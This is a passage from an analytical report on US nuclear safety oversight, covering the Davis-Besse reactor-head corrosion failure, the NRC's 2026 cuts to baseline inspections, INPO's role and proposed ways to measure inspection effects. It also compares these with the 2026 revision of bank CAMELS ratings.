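An accident at one plant can also threaten every other owner's business, and this risk is much bigger than the one they share through insurance. Camacho notes that the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan halted an expected revival of nuclear construction in the United States and spurred Germany to phase out nuclear power. German operators lost their reactors because of the accident, though they owed its victims nothing. Devanney is probably right that the owners set up INPO because they depended on one another, but he seems to overstate how much of that dependence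 came from Price-Anderson.

Shared risk gives chief executives a reason to press each other to improve, and that pressure gives each of them a reason to improve their own plants. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributed INPO's success to top executives' involvement and harsh but private peer review, and played down the role of federal authority and costly penalties. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, which owned the Cook nuclear station, told the journal that chief executives' involvement was the key.

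Morris was one of the executives he was praising, so his view is weak evidence by itself. But it fits the small size of the saving better than the premium explanation does. Having to explain a rating of 4 to the heads of every other nuclear company would surely matter more to chief executives of large utilities than a saving of $0.9 million, which few of them would notice.

Peer pressure also has limits. At Peach Bottom, INPO's private criticism achieved little until the NRC had closed the plant, but a slightly higher insurance bill probably would not have persuaded the executives sooner.

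## Davis-Besse: what the indicators and ratings missed

INPO had at least recognised that Peach Bottom was in decline. At Davis-Besse, a one-reactor plant on Lake Erie in Ohio, the NRC considered the owner, FirstEnergy, a good performer until March 2002, when workers found a hole in the top of the reactor vessel.

### How acid ate through the steel

The reactor vessel is the steel tank that holds the core. Its head is an 80-ton lid more than six inches thick. At Davis-Besse, 69 vertical tubes called nozzles passed through the head, most of them for control rods. The cooling water contains boric acid, which helps control the chain reaction but can corrode carbon steel, so a thin layer of stainless steel lines the inside of the head.

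The nickel alloy in the nozzles can crack after years in hot water under stress. Water that leaks through a crack usually flashes to steam and leaves dry acid crystals, which do little harm. But GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) explains that some of the acid can stay wet under the dry crust and become more concentrated and far more corrosive. An industry study in 1987 had found that the wet acid could eat away up to four inches of steel a year, fast enough to get through the head in about 20 months.

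In March 2002 a crew was repairing a cracked nozzle when it tipped to one side, though the six inches of steel around it should have held it in place. Workers then found a cavity in the steel the size of a pineapple, which reached the stainless lining. The lining was less than a third of an inch thick and was not designed to hold the reactor's pressure, but it had been holding it, and it bulged slightly and showed signs of cracking. If it had burst, water would have poured out of the vessel, and only the emergency systems could have kept the core covered. The NRC preliminarily estimated that the head would have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

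### Four years of warning signs

The corrosion had gone on for at least four years. Leakage from unidentified places in the cooling system had been about 0.06 gallons a minute or less. In 1998 it rose to as much as 0.8, mostly because of a relief valve. FirstEnergy fixed the valve in 1999, but leakage settled at 0.15 to 0.25 gallons a minute, well above the old level. The legal limit was 1 gallon a minute, so neither the company nor the NRC pursued the matter.

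Boric acid was also collecting all over the containment building. Staff had seldom needed to clean the building's air coolers before 1998, but they cleaned them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. The filters on the radiation monitors normally lasted a month, but at times staff had to change them daily. In 1999 the filters began to turn reddish-brown. A laboratory identified the discoloring material as iron oxide, probably from a very small steam leak, which meant that acid was corroding steel somewhere in the building.

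The NRC's own inquiry, the September 2002 *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, describes how the plant's staff explained these signs away. They blamed leaking flanges above the head, even after a 1999 inspection found no flange leaks. During the refuelling shutdown of April 2000, they found red-brown deposits on the head and started to wash them off. Someone removed the cleaning equipment after the first day without asking the engineer in charge, and the crew reinstalled the head on schedule with acid still on it. The plant's auditors praised the cleaning as thorough, but they had not looked at the head or the videotapes of it.

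### What the grades said

From the start of the ROP in April 2000 until the discovery of the hole, every result at Davis-Besse was green, which put the plant in column 1 of the Action Matrix. The NRC issued many green findings there, but none were about the leak or the acid. In April 2002, a month after the discovery, the NRC held a public meeting near the plant to present its assessment for the previous year. The assessment placed Davis-Besse among the best plants in the country, as the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) pointed out in *The NRC's Reactor Oversight Process* (2011).

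Lochbaum (2014), in *Nuclear Power Safety Report Cards*, noted that the colours were all green even for the first quarter of 2002, when the plant shut down. The NRC did issue two white findings about work in that quarter, but they concerned radiation protection during a job on 20 February, and the agency did not settle their colour until a year later.

INPO's rating of the plant was confidential, so it is hard to compare with the NRC's. The task force wrote that some third-party reviews had recorded the long history of leaks without connecting the symptoms. Those reviews may have included INPO's evaluations. The task force also recommended that the NRC find an independent check on its own assessments. The agency now compares its yearly conclusions with INPO's, which helps only if INPO has noticed something the NRC missed.

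### Why the plant ran past the deadline

In spring 2001 inspectors at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around several nozzles. Such a crack can eventually cut a nozzle loose and let the pressure blow it out of the head. In August the NRC asked the owners of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why waiting was safe. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its refuelling shutdown at the end of March.

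NRC staff judged in September that Davis-Besse failed four of the agency's five safety principles for such decisions. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles and leaks. Any leak through the vessel would have breached the plant's licence, but officials thought they needed direct proof of a leak to order a shutdown on those grounds, and they could get that proof only if the plant shut down. They instead drafted an order based on a potentially hazardous condition and sent it to the commissioners in November.

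The NRC never issued the shutdown order. Instead, it accepted FirstEnergy's offer to shut down by 16 February and, until then, to run the reactor seven degrees Fahrenheit cooler and assign an operator to start emergency cooling by hand if a nozzle blew out. An NRC official told GAO that the measures were "window dressing", and the agency later learned that the operator would have other duties.

GAO reconstructed the risk estimate behind the decision. The NRC put the chance of a nozzle failure at 1 in 50 a year, and the chance that such a failure would damage the core at about 1 in 370:

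added core damage frequency = 1/50 × 1/370 = about 1 in 18,500 a year

added risk over seven weeks = about 5 in a million

An inspection finding that added a risk of 5 in a million would have been white. The NRC's guidance for temporarily relaxing a plant's operating limits treated anything above 0.5 in a million as unacceptable, so the estimated risk was about ten times that limit. NRC officials disputed that they had used this number, and said they had accepted higher temporary risks elsewhere.

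The larger problem was that the calculation covered only cracks that could eject a nozzle. The arithmetic was correct, but the analysts left out corrosion of the head, which was already happening and which an internal NRC memo had discussed as a possibility in 1994. A later NRC analysis put the probability of core damage in the year before the shutdown at about 6 in 1,000, counting the hole together with other faults at the plant. That is more than a hundred times the yearly figure from 2001.

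### The red finding and the bill

In 2003 the NRC gave a red rating to FirstEnergy's failure to control the corrosion. By then the rating could hardly affect the response, because the plant had been under the special process for long shutdowns for about a year. That process required a significant finding at the time, and Davis-Besse had none when the NRC applied it, so the NRC had to depart from its own criteria.

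The reactor stayed shut for two years. FirstEnergy replaced the head and the plant's managers, and the shutdown cost the company about $640 million, including $348 million for replacement electricity. The NRC allowed a restart in March 2004 on condition that outsiders assess the plant's safety culture every year for five years. In 2009, the NRC concluded that the company had dealt with the organisational causes.

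The two penalties together came to about 5 per cent of what the shutdown cost. The NRC proposed a fine of $5.45 million in 2005, its largest ever. In January 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution, and accepted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC when arguing for the later inspection date.

FirstEnergy also filed a property insurance claim with NEIL, reportedly for about $200 million. Consultants working on the claim argued that most of the cavity had formed in the last months before the shutdown. A claim for a sudden failure would presumably be easier to make than one for years of neglect. But the company had earlier told the NRC that the corrosion had gone on for years, and in May 2007 the agency demanded an explanation.

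### What the reviews blamed

The task force concluded that the event was preventable. The NRC and the industry had known about cracked nozzles and acid corrosion for more than a decade but had not followed up. After finding a cracked nozzle in 1991, France brought in much stricter inspections and began replacing vessel heads. The NRC had a procedure for inspecting plants' corrosion programmes, but inspectors used it at only 15 reactors in ten years. The agency cancelled it for lack of use in September 2001, a few weeks after asking for the nozzle inspections.

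The task force also found that the NRC had been paying little attention to Davis-Besse. In 1999, when the symptoms were at their worst, the agency spent 1,422 inspection hours there, compared with an average of 2,558 for single-reactor sites in the region. UCS describes a circle in which a good reputation led to fewer inspections, which produced fewer findings, which confirmed the reputation. The hours support that account, although part of the shortfall came from a vacancy that left the plant with one resident inspector for about a year.

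The reviewers disagreed most about the delayed inspection. The NRC's own Inspector General reported in December 2002 that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The Inspector General also thought the NRC had set itself an unreasonably high standard of proof. Meserve (2003), then the NRC's chairman, replied in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* that both findings were wrong. He said the staff had agreed unanimously that there was no significant safety concern, and that the cracks turned out to be within the range they had predicted. The Commission conceded only that the staff should have documented the decision sooner and understood FirstEnergy's promises better.

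Meserve had a point about hindsight, since the staff did not know about the hole. But the inspection was meant to find out what condition the head was in, and being right about the cracks did not make it safe to wait. GAO found nothing in the records to support or refute the Inspector General on the question of money. The NRC kept no notes of the meeting where it made the decision and took a year to write down its reasons.

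GAO also criticized the NRC more broadly for having no good way to spot a decline in how a company was run. It recommended that the agency develop one, along with guidance on when to shut a plant down. The NRC rejected both recommendations. It said that getting involved in those aspects of a licensee's operations would amount to managing the plant.

### Wrong measures or unused evidence?

One reading of the case is that the NRC measured the wrong things. The indicator for coolant leaks turns white at half the legal limit, so the threshold at Davis-Besse was 0.5 gallons a minute. FirstEnergy later estimated that the nozzle beside the cavity had leaked 0.025 gallons a minute, a twentieth of that threshold. The task force noted that the indicator would have been white in 1999 if the ROP had existed then. But most of that year's leak came from the relief valve, and inspectors who investigated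 might well have stopped once they found the valve leak.

The ROP also kept the leak and the rust out of inspection reports, because after April 2000 inspectors could report only issues that were more than minor. One resident inspector believed that clogged filters were outside the programme's scope. The task force thought this was a misunderstanding, but it was an easy one to make.

The other reading is that the NRC already had the evidence and did not use it. By spring 2000 the resident inspectors knew most or all of what they needed: the leak had persisted for years, steel was corroding somewhere in the building, and workers had found acid on the head in three refuelling shutdowns in a row. A plant report from that April described about 15 gallons of red-brown deposits. The senior resident inspector knew about the acid but assumed the company would deal with it, and did not tell his supervisor.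 When a team came in February 2001 to check how well the plant fixed its problems, it saw a one-line summary of the April report, chose other cases to examine, and concluded that the plant was resolving its problems properly.

This second reading explains more. The older inspection programme had no rule keeping such observations out of inspection reports, and five consecutive reports in 1999 discussed the leak or its symptoms, but they led to no action. The company's false statements can't account for the failure either, because its own records described the deposits accurately. The inspectors lacked training in this kind of corrosion and had to divide their attention among thousands of reports a year.

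The grades still did some harm, because they gave busy managers a reason to look elsewhere. A more sensitive leak indicator might have caught this hole, but someone would have had to foresee the problem to choose the right threshold. In its early remedies, the NRC relied more on people. It trained inspectors to recognise acid corrosion and had resident inspectors read every new problem report at their plant, which GAO estimated would take about half an hour a day.

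### Adding safety culture to the ROP

FirstEnergy's managers had put production ahead of safety, and no indicator measured that. Mainly to save money, they postponed for about ten years a modification that would have made the head easier to inspect. They restarted the reactor with known leaks and treated cleaning the coolers as routine maintenance. The number of engineers fell from 218 in 1991 to 123 in 2001.

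Despite its objection to GAO's recommendation, the NRC revised the ROP in July 2006 to take more account of safety culture. The three cross-cutting areas (human performance, fixing problems, and workers' freedom to raise concerns) had been part of the programme since 2000. The revision divided them into more specific aspects of safety culture, which inspectors use to classify the causes of findings. It also made safety culture part of the supplemental inspections for plants with serious results.

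A cross-cutting issue can lead the NRC to request a self-assessment and pay closer attention in later inspections. It can't lead to a fine or a shutdown, or move a plant to a higher column. This restraint is defensible, because inspectors' judgements about attitudes are harder to verify than a failed pump, and a licensee could keep disputing them. But it also allows a company with a documented culture problem to remain in column 1.

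The revised system probably would not have caught the problems at Davis-Besse. The NRC identifies cross-cutting issues from accumulated findings, and it had no findings about the leak. It examines safety culture more closely only when a plant's results put it in column 3 or higher, and Davis-Besse's results were all green. Under the stricter screen of 2026, rust on a filter would probably count as minor. The clogged filters repeatedly put the radiation monitors out of service, which might count as more than minor, but only if an inspector saw the outages as more than a nuisance. The loss of 95 engineers would not have been a finding unless it broke a specific requirement.

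## Whether good grades justify fewer inspections

Davis-Besse was in column 1 of the Action Matrix when workers found the hole in its reactor head. Almost every American reactor is in column 1 now. In March 2026 the NRC cut the baseline inspection by more than a third, citing the fleet's good record.

### The record for 2025

NRC (2026) placed 90 of the 95 reactors in column 1 for 2025. The other five were Hope Creek, Unit 2 of the South Texas Project, V.C. Summer, and both reactors at Watts Bar. They were in column 2 because each had one or two white results to resolve.

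The average column for the year was therefore 1.05. Between the end of 2000 and the end of 2023 it was 1.22, according to *Reactor Performance* (2024), a table by the anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear. Fort Calhoun in Nebraska, which has since closed, had the worst average, at 2.28. Extra inspection also used to be common. By 2006 the NRC had given more than three-quarters of the 103 operating plants some oversight beyond the baseline, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission*.

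Some of the improvement comes from the 2023 rule change that lets plants return to column 1 sooner. The 2025 grades also follow an incomplete year of inspection. The NRC rated itself red on completion of the baseline inspection programme because a government shutdown disrupted the last quarter (Aird, 2026, *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2025*).

### The trends since 2000

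A single good year would be weak grounds for inspecting less, so NRC staff looked at four measures over the life of the ROP.

| Measure, per year | Change | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Accident precursors | Down about 60% | Over the 25 years from 2000 |
| Scrams | Down about half | Average since 2020 against the ROP's first five years |
| Greater-than-green findings | Down about 70% | Average since 2015 against 2000 to 2014 |
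| Greater-than-green indicators | Down 86% | Average for 2015 to 2024 against 2000 to 2014 |

An accident precursor is an event or equipment fault that brought a plant measurably closer to core damage. Thirteen reactors closed during the period and four started or restarted, but the staff got essentially the same results when they counted per reactor. However, their comparison periods are inconsistent, and the scram figure leaves out about 15 years in the middle. Scrams also rose slightly in 2023 and 2024.

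The fall in greater-than-green findings is also ambiguous. The staff attributed some of it to new thresholds for security findings, and much of the rest to modifications that made any one equipment failure less dangerous. *Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, the commissioner's vote on the staff's proposal, mentions the changes plants made after the Fukushima accident.

The failed pump in the earlier example added 5.8 in a million to core damage frequency, so the finding was white. If the licensee then bought another backup that would work nine times in ten, the same failure would add only 0.58 in a million, and the finding would be green. The plant would be safer, which is a fair reason to worry less about any one broken pump. But the maintenance department would have made the same mistake, so the green finding is no evidence that the department needs less checking.

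### What the Commission cut

The staff were working under instructions that favoured fewer inspections. A 2024 law, the ADVANCE Act, required the NRC to identify improvements to its inspection programmes, and a presidential order in May 2025 told it to revise the Reactor Oversight Process to "reduce unnecessary burdens". The staff acknowledged that they could not calculate the right number of inspection hours from the trends, but judged that better performance warranted fewer hours.

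They proposed the following annual hours for a typical site with two reactors.

| Inspection area | Before | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Problem-fixing, indicators and follow-up of events | 327 | 165 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 |

The staff's text gives the old total as 2,012 hours, but the cut is 38 per cent either way. The cut includes a change from July 2025, when inspectors began to check the minimum number of items each procedure allows instead of an average number. It also includes the security cuts, which the Commission voted on separately.

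The NRC kept all seven cornerstones and at least two resident inspectors at each plant. It abolished five of the residents' procedures, which covered flood protection, heat exchangers, maintenance, plant modifications and the accuracy of licensees' performance indicators. It moved the parts most important to risk into other inspections. The staff also proposed spending less time on boric acid corrosion.

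Plants have had problems with several of these subjects before. Bad flood barriers helped put Arkansas Nuclear One in column 4, and boric acid corrosion caused the hole at Davis-Besse. Inspectors can still examine both subjects, and the staff added hours to some of the procedures that absorbed the old ones. But inspectors can more easily skip a subject in a busy year if it has fewer hours or no procedure of its own.

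On 25 March 2026 the Commission approved most of the plan and changed two inspections. The staff had wanted to abolish the team inspection of how well each licensee finds and fixes its own problems. The commissioners kept it but reduced its frequency from every two years to every three, cut the team from four inspectors to two, and narrowed its scope. Wright argued in *Commissioner Wright’s Comments on SECY-26-0014* that resident inspectors could not replace the fresh perspective of a visiting team.

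The Commission went further than the staff on engineering inspections, which look for design errors and neglected equipment before anything fails. These had averaged 280 hours a year. The staff proposed 175, in an annual visit, and the Commission approved the same visit once every three years, which averages about 58. Obadina and Siwy, in *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, put the restored problem-fixing inspection at 35 hours a year. Together these changes would lower the staff's total again:

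1,245 − 117 + 35 = 1,163 hours a year

That is about 42 per cent below the old total, but the NRC kept the figure of 38 per cent in its public explanation, *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*.

### How far the counts depend on inspectors

An inspector who looks harder or records smaller problems reports more green findings at the same plant. This is why the number of green findings differed so much between NRC regions in 2013, and why it fell after the agency issued new guidance in 2015. The number was lowest in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted inspections, and then rose until 2024, though plants presumably did not become much safer in 2020 and then less safe.

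NRC staff separate the green findings that inspectors identify from "self-revealed" ones, which come to light when equipment fails or the plant is disturbed. Self-revealed findings fell by 25 to 50 per cent over 20 years, depending on the years compared. Inspector-identified findings fell much more steeply between 2015 and 2020, and then rose more than self-revealed findings did. Self-revealed findings are the better guide to plant performance, and they suggest a real improvement, though a smaller one than the 70 and 86 per cent falls in the more serious results suggest.

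The staff recognised this problem and relied less on green findings when judging the fleet, but they still used them to decide which inspections to cut, comparing how many findings each procedure produced in total and per hour. Jeremy Groom, an NRC official, defended the cuts in an internal video by saying that the security, radiation and emergency programmes "don't yield a lot of findings" (Nilsen, *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown*, CNN). A low yield may mean that an inspection is wasted, or that licensees keep those programmes in order because they know someone will check.

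Low yield is an especially poor measure of an engineering inspection's value. Marzano (2026) pointed out in *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014* that these inspections mostly produce green findings because they look for equipment that is close to failing but has not yet failed. If inspections are judged by the colour of their findings, one that catches a weak pump early will always look less valuable than one done after the pump has broken.

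Scrams and accident precursors are better evidence. A scram is hard to miss and leaves little room for judgement, and the NRC has kept its criteria for precursors fairly constant. Some precursors are hidden faults that somebody must discover, so the precursor count still depends partly on inspection. Neither measure gives much warning of slow decay. The corrosion at Davis-Besse went on for at least four years without causing a scram.

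### What the trends can support

The fleet probably did improve, but the trends can't show whether it would have improved with far fewer inspections, because the NRC was inspecting heavily the whole time.

The staff argued that performance had improved much faster than inspection had shrunk, since baseline inspection fell only from 2,165 hours in 2000 to 2,012. In *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, Crowell called this somewhat misleading, because the hours had risen to nearly 2,400 between 2007 and 2012. His correction gives the staff some support, because scrams are less frequent now than in the ROP's first years even though the NRC has cut inspection by about 16 per cent from its peak. If every hour had been essential, one might have expected some sign of trouble.

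That is a reason to try another moderate cut. It is much weaker support for dropping to 1,245 hours or fewer, because the ROP has never run near that level. The safe minimum might be 1,200 hours or 1,900, and 25 years of data from above 2,000 can't show which.

The cut also departs from the original logic of the Action Matrix, in which a bad grade brings more inspection but a good grade was never supposed to reduce the baseline. An NRC official made this case in Nuclear Plant Journal (2019) against an earlier proposal to inspect good performers less, arguing that the designers of the ROP had meant the baseline as a minimum. Unlike that proposal, the 2026 decision lowers the minimum for every plant. A licensee with a mediocre record gets the same reduction as the best one, until a white or worse result brings back some inspectors.

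### Objections inside and outside the NRC

The staff themselves wrote that the main dangers of ending large team inspections were that the NRC might miss some hidden faults and might take longer to notice the first signs of decline. The agency's Region III office, which oversees plants in the Midwest, including Davis-Besse, refused to concur, according to the staff's sign-off sheet. The NRC has not published the objection, but Crowell's vote describes a dissenting staff view that raising the threshold for green findings while abolishing the problem-fixing team inspection would let problems grow before anyone dealt with them.

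An NRC employee who spoke to Nilsen anonymously said inspectors had found problems that the plants had missed, including some significant safety problems. The employee expected the agency to miss more of them, but didn't expect another Three Mile Island. The official in Nuclear Plant Journal said in 2019 that licensees often assess themselves before a big engineering inspection, and inspectors still find problems that the licensees missed.

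V.C. Summer, one of the plants in column 2 for 2025, shows how long such a problem can last. According to *NRC issues white safety finding to V.C. Summer*, a news item reposted on NukeWorker, an inspection that ended in March 2026 found that the licensee had not properly planned or carried out maintenance on part of an emergency feedwater pump since 2017. The NRC rated the finding white. The licensee had missed the problem for eight years, which supports keeping inspectors. But inspectors had also missed it during those years, with baseline inspections at roughly the old level, so more hours don't guarantee that they will check the right equipment.

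NRC's *Summary of the Staff's Evaluation of the Proposed More-than-Minor (MTM) Screening Criteria* addresses the worry about early warning. Licensees must still correct every violation, however small. Inspection reports will list noteworthy problems that fall below the new threshold so later inspectors can follow up. If headquarters agrees, inspectors can still write a finding when a problem keeps recurring or uses up a large part of a safety margin.

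These are useful protections, and the list of noteworthy problems could preserve some of the evidence that green findings used to provide. The staff also named four features of their plan that would let the NRC keep watching safety culture, and the first was a yearly engineering inspection. The Commission then reduced that inspection to once every three years, so the staff's reassurance no longer fits the programme the Commission approved. Crowell and Marzano had wanted to keep the inspection annual until the NRC had studied the effects.

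### When the NRC will check the results

The Commission ordered several reviews:

- The staff will review the new engineering inspections 24 months after they begin. This replaces a review of the previous engineering programme, which dates only from 2023 and which the NRC never finished evaluating.
- A broader self-assessment is due by December 2028. After it, the staff will consider whether the NRC's agreement with INPO needs updating.
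- The staff must assess the combined effect of all the changes within 24 months of issuing the final rules that overhaul reactor regulation. Those rules were still at the proposal stage in September 2026, as gHale (2026), in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, reported.

The staff's 2028 self-assessment of whether the new programme works may come too early, because some plants may not have had an engineering inspection under it by then. Marzano expected the first three-year cycle of inspections to end in December 2029 and asked for another assessment then, but the Commission's decision does not include one.

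The Commission said the staff could restore inspections after "a significant decline in safety performance" but did not define that phrase. The decision also left out Crowell's request that the staff specify by the end of 2026 which indicators they would watch and what would count as harm. Under the Action Matrix, a licensee knows in advance which results will bring more inspectors, but the NRC has set no similar threshold for reversing its own cuts.

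Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, the senior minority members of the subcommittees that fund the NRC, raised the same issue in a letter of 18 September 2026 (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). They were mainly concerned about proposed changes to radiation limits, but they also asked for the baseline data against which the NRC would measure its reforms, the staff's formal objections, and the results that would make the agency restore a requirement. These were the right questions, and the NRC should have been able to answer them before the vote.

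Restoring inspection hours could also be slow. The Commission wants to prepare regional inspectors for licensing work as the agency shifts resources toward licensing, and experienced inspectors are hard to replace. Crowell recalled that the reviews of Three Mile Island had blamed the NRC for concentrating on new plants and neglecting those already running.

### Whether INPO fills the gap

The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, has defended the cuts partly by pointing to the industry's own safety culture. He told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". This is true in the sense that INPO looks at much more than compliance.

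But since 2021 INPO has also replaced some of its full reviews with visits by a basic team of four, so fewer outsiders from each organisation will visit a plant that has good grades from both. INPO's criticism may also have little effect without the NRC's power to close a plant, as at Peach Bottom.

Crowell wrote that INPO's work complements independent oversight but does not replace it. Marzano noted that the changes leave the NRC relying more on licensees to find their own faults, which is why the Commission will reconsider its agreement with INPO. That review will not start until after the 2028 assessment, and until then the NRC will rely more on INPO under terms the two agreed in 2022, when the NRC did far more inspection itself.

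The research on INPO's effect is thin. The 1998 MIT work that Camacho cited is Khan's master's thesis, *The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations*. Khan built a computer model of how information moves through INPO and the industry, and connected it to an existing model of a nuclear utility. The simulation shows how shared lessons could make a plant run better if the model's assumptions are right. It doesn't test those assumptions, and it can't separate INPO's influence from the NRC's.

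Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, used plant data to study a different cause of improvement, the sale of reactors to independent companies. Regulated utilities sold about half of the country's reactors this way after states restructured their electricity markets. Hausman compared the change in safety at the sold reactors with the change at the others over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences. Safety improved after the sales, and the reactors generated more electricity. An independent owner loses revenue whenever a reactor stops, so it has a strong reason to prevent faults. Some of the fleet's improvement may therefore have come from the change in ownership rather than from NRC or INPO grading.

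### How to separate the two effects

No published study appears to have isolated INPO's effect from the NRC's. Both have overseen every plant for more than four decades, so there are no unrated plants to compare. To separate the two effects, a researcher would need plants that got more attention from one organisation while the other's attention stayed the same.

The new inspection schedule could provide this. Over three years, some plants will have their engineering inspection early and others late. If the NRC drew the order by lot, the two groups should otherwise be alike, and the effect would be:

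effect of inspection = change at plants inspected early − change at plants inspected late

INPO could similarly draw lots to decide which plants get a full review in a given year and which get the four-person visit. Some plants would have both a recent NRC inspection and a full INPO review, some only the inspection, some only the review, and some neither. Comparing these four groups would separate the effect of the inspection from that of the review and show whether one organisation can replace the other. INPO would have to share its schedule with the researchers, but it could keep its ratings secret.

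Scrams alone would be too rare to give a clear answer. Suppose each group had 48 reactors averaging 0.6 scrams a year, or about 29 scrams per group each year. The two totals would often differ by 8, and occasionally by 15, just by chance. A one-year study would probably miss any effect that changed the scram rate by less than about half. Researchers would do better to count more frequent events, such as failures of safety equipment in routine tests.

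Researchers could study the effect of the NRC's grades by comparing plants just above and just below a colour threshold. A finding that adds 0.9 in a million to core damage frequency is green, and one that adds 1.1 in a million is white. The lapses are almost equally serious, but only the white one normally brings a supplemental inspection. If the plants just above the line later had fewer equipment failures, the grade itself would probably be the cause. However, licensees contest findings near a threshold most strongly, and those that win may differ from those that lose. Researchers could reduce this problem by using the NRC's preliminary estimates.

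The NRC's 2026 reforms will be much harder to evaluate. The agency approved the cut in inspection hours for all sites, when it could have started with half of them and used the rest for comparison. It also raised the threshold for green findings in the same decision, so the number of findings should fall even if plants get worse.

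## CAMELS and SALP: ratings that rest on examiners' judgement

The NRC now grades plants mostly by fixed thresholds, but for about two decades before 2000 a panel of its managers read the evidence on each plant and chose a score. The NRC gave up these scores, known as SALP, after failing to deal with several badly run plants. American bank supervisors still choose scores in much the same way for their CAMELS ratings, which they have used since 1979.

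### How a bank gets its CAMELS rating

CAMELS is named after the six components that examiners rate:

- Capital adequacy: whether the bank has enough of its owners' money to absorb losses
- Asset quality: how likely borrowers are to repay the bank's loans
- Management: how well directors and executives run the bank and control its risks
- Earnings: whether profits are large and steady enough to support the bank
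- Liquidity: whether the bank can pay depositors and other creditors on time
- Sensitivity to market risk: how much the bank would lose if interest rates or prices moved against it

Examiners rate each component from 1 (best) to 5 and give the bank a composite rating on the same scale. The composite is usually close to the component ratings, but it isn't an average. Under rules from 1996, examiners give management "special consideration" when they set the composite, according to the Federal Register (2026) notice that proposed changing those rules.

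Suppose a bank has sound finances, but its directors ignore their auditors and have no plan for replacing the chief executive. Examiners give management a 3 and each of the other five components a 2. The average is 2.17, but an examiner who expects the weak management to cause losses later could reasonably give the bank a composite rating of 3.

Federal and state agencies rate more than 8,500 institutions this way, from the smallest credit unions to the largest global banks, according to Morgan Lewis' *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026). Examiners normally visit every 12 months, though some banks qualify for an 18-month cycle. Law360's *Regulators Expand Examination Cycle For More Banks* reported that a rule issued in September 2026 could move nearly 200 more banks to the 18-month cycle.

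A bank with a poor rating can be barred from merging or opening branches, can lose its legal status as "well managed", and is more likely to face enforcement, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CAMELS Reform Arrives* (2026). The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) also uses the ratings when it sets each bank's insurance premium.

Federal rules keep CAMELS ratings confidential, even from depositors, and a bank can't advertise a 1, the best rating. Publishing a 4, the second-worst, could lead depositors to withdraw their money and cause a weak bank to fail. Nuclear plants can't suffer a bank run, and the risk of one is a stronger reason for secrecy than INPO's concern that publishing ratings would make interviews less frank.

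A 2025 study by Correia and colleagues, cited in the Federal Register notice, found CAMELS ratings more informative about bank failures than balance-sheet figures alone. Some of that advantage may come from examiners' access to loan files that outsiders never see, rather than from their judgement. The notice also cites Kupiec and colleagues (2017), who found that banks lent much less after a downgrade. The researchers tried to control for other causes, but a bank in trouble would probably have cut its lending anyway.

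Researchers can test whether CAMELS ratings predict bank failures because there are thousands of banks and some fail. Nobody could check the NRC's scores against core damage this way, because no American power reactor has suffered it since Three Mile Island.

### The 2026 revision of CAMELS

Banks have long complained that examiners give management too much weight. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), through which the agencies agree on common standards, reviewed the ratings from 2000 to 2025 and found that the management rating had influenced the composite rating more than any other component had, especially in recent years.

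That finding supports the banks less than it appears to. In good years most banks have healthy capital and earnings, so they may differ mainly in management. Differences in management would then explain most of the variation in composite ratings even if examiners weighed every component equally.

In May 2026 the FFIEC proposed the first major revision in 30 years. The proposal would:

- end the "special consideration" for management
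- generally reserve a management rating of 3 or worse for weaknesses that create "material financial risk", with exceptions such as unreliable reporting or serious breaches of the law
- stop examiners from giving a composite of 4 or 5 for weak risk management alone, unless the bank's finances have visibly deteriorated or are at material risk
- drop several factors from the management rating, including succession planning and how well the bank responds to auditors and supervisors

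Under these rules, the bank in the example would probably get a 2 for management and a 2 overall, because nothing has yet gone wrong with its finances. The change closely resembles the NRC's stricter screen for inspection findings, which the agency had approved two months earlier. Under both, a weakness counts only once it has had a more concrete effect.

Banks, credit unions and supervisors all objected that the proposal left "material financial risk" undefined (Campbell 2026, *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire*). The banking industry wanted tighter limits on downgrades and suggested that the agencies might abolish the management rating, according to Law360's *Banking Industry Pushes For Lighter Load On 'Camels'*. Rossi (2026), in *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs*, argued that less scrutiny of management would stop supervisors from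 spotting future problems.

The FFIEC partly agreed with Rossi. It acknowledged in its notice that banks might neglect risk controls that no longer affected their ratings. It also acknowledged that the ratings might become less informative, but it thought this unlikely and expected the drawbacks of the change to be modest.

The FFIEC (2026) announced its final revisions on 4 December. They keep the basic structure and focus the ratings on factors that materially affect a bank's finances and risks. Each agency must still adopt them. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, expects to issue its own proposal soon, and its examiners will use the old system until the OCC adopts the new one, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026).

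The revision is part of a broader shift. KPMG's *Proposed Revisions to the CAMELS Rating System* (2026) noted that the Federal Reserve had already changed its separate ratings for large institutions, and that the agencies were removing harm to a bank's reputation from the risks they assess. In August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC told their examiners to concentrate on material financial risks, according to Sanneh's *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (2026).

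### SALP and the Watch List

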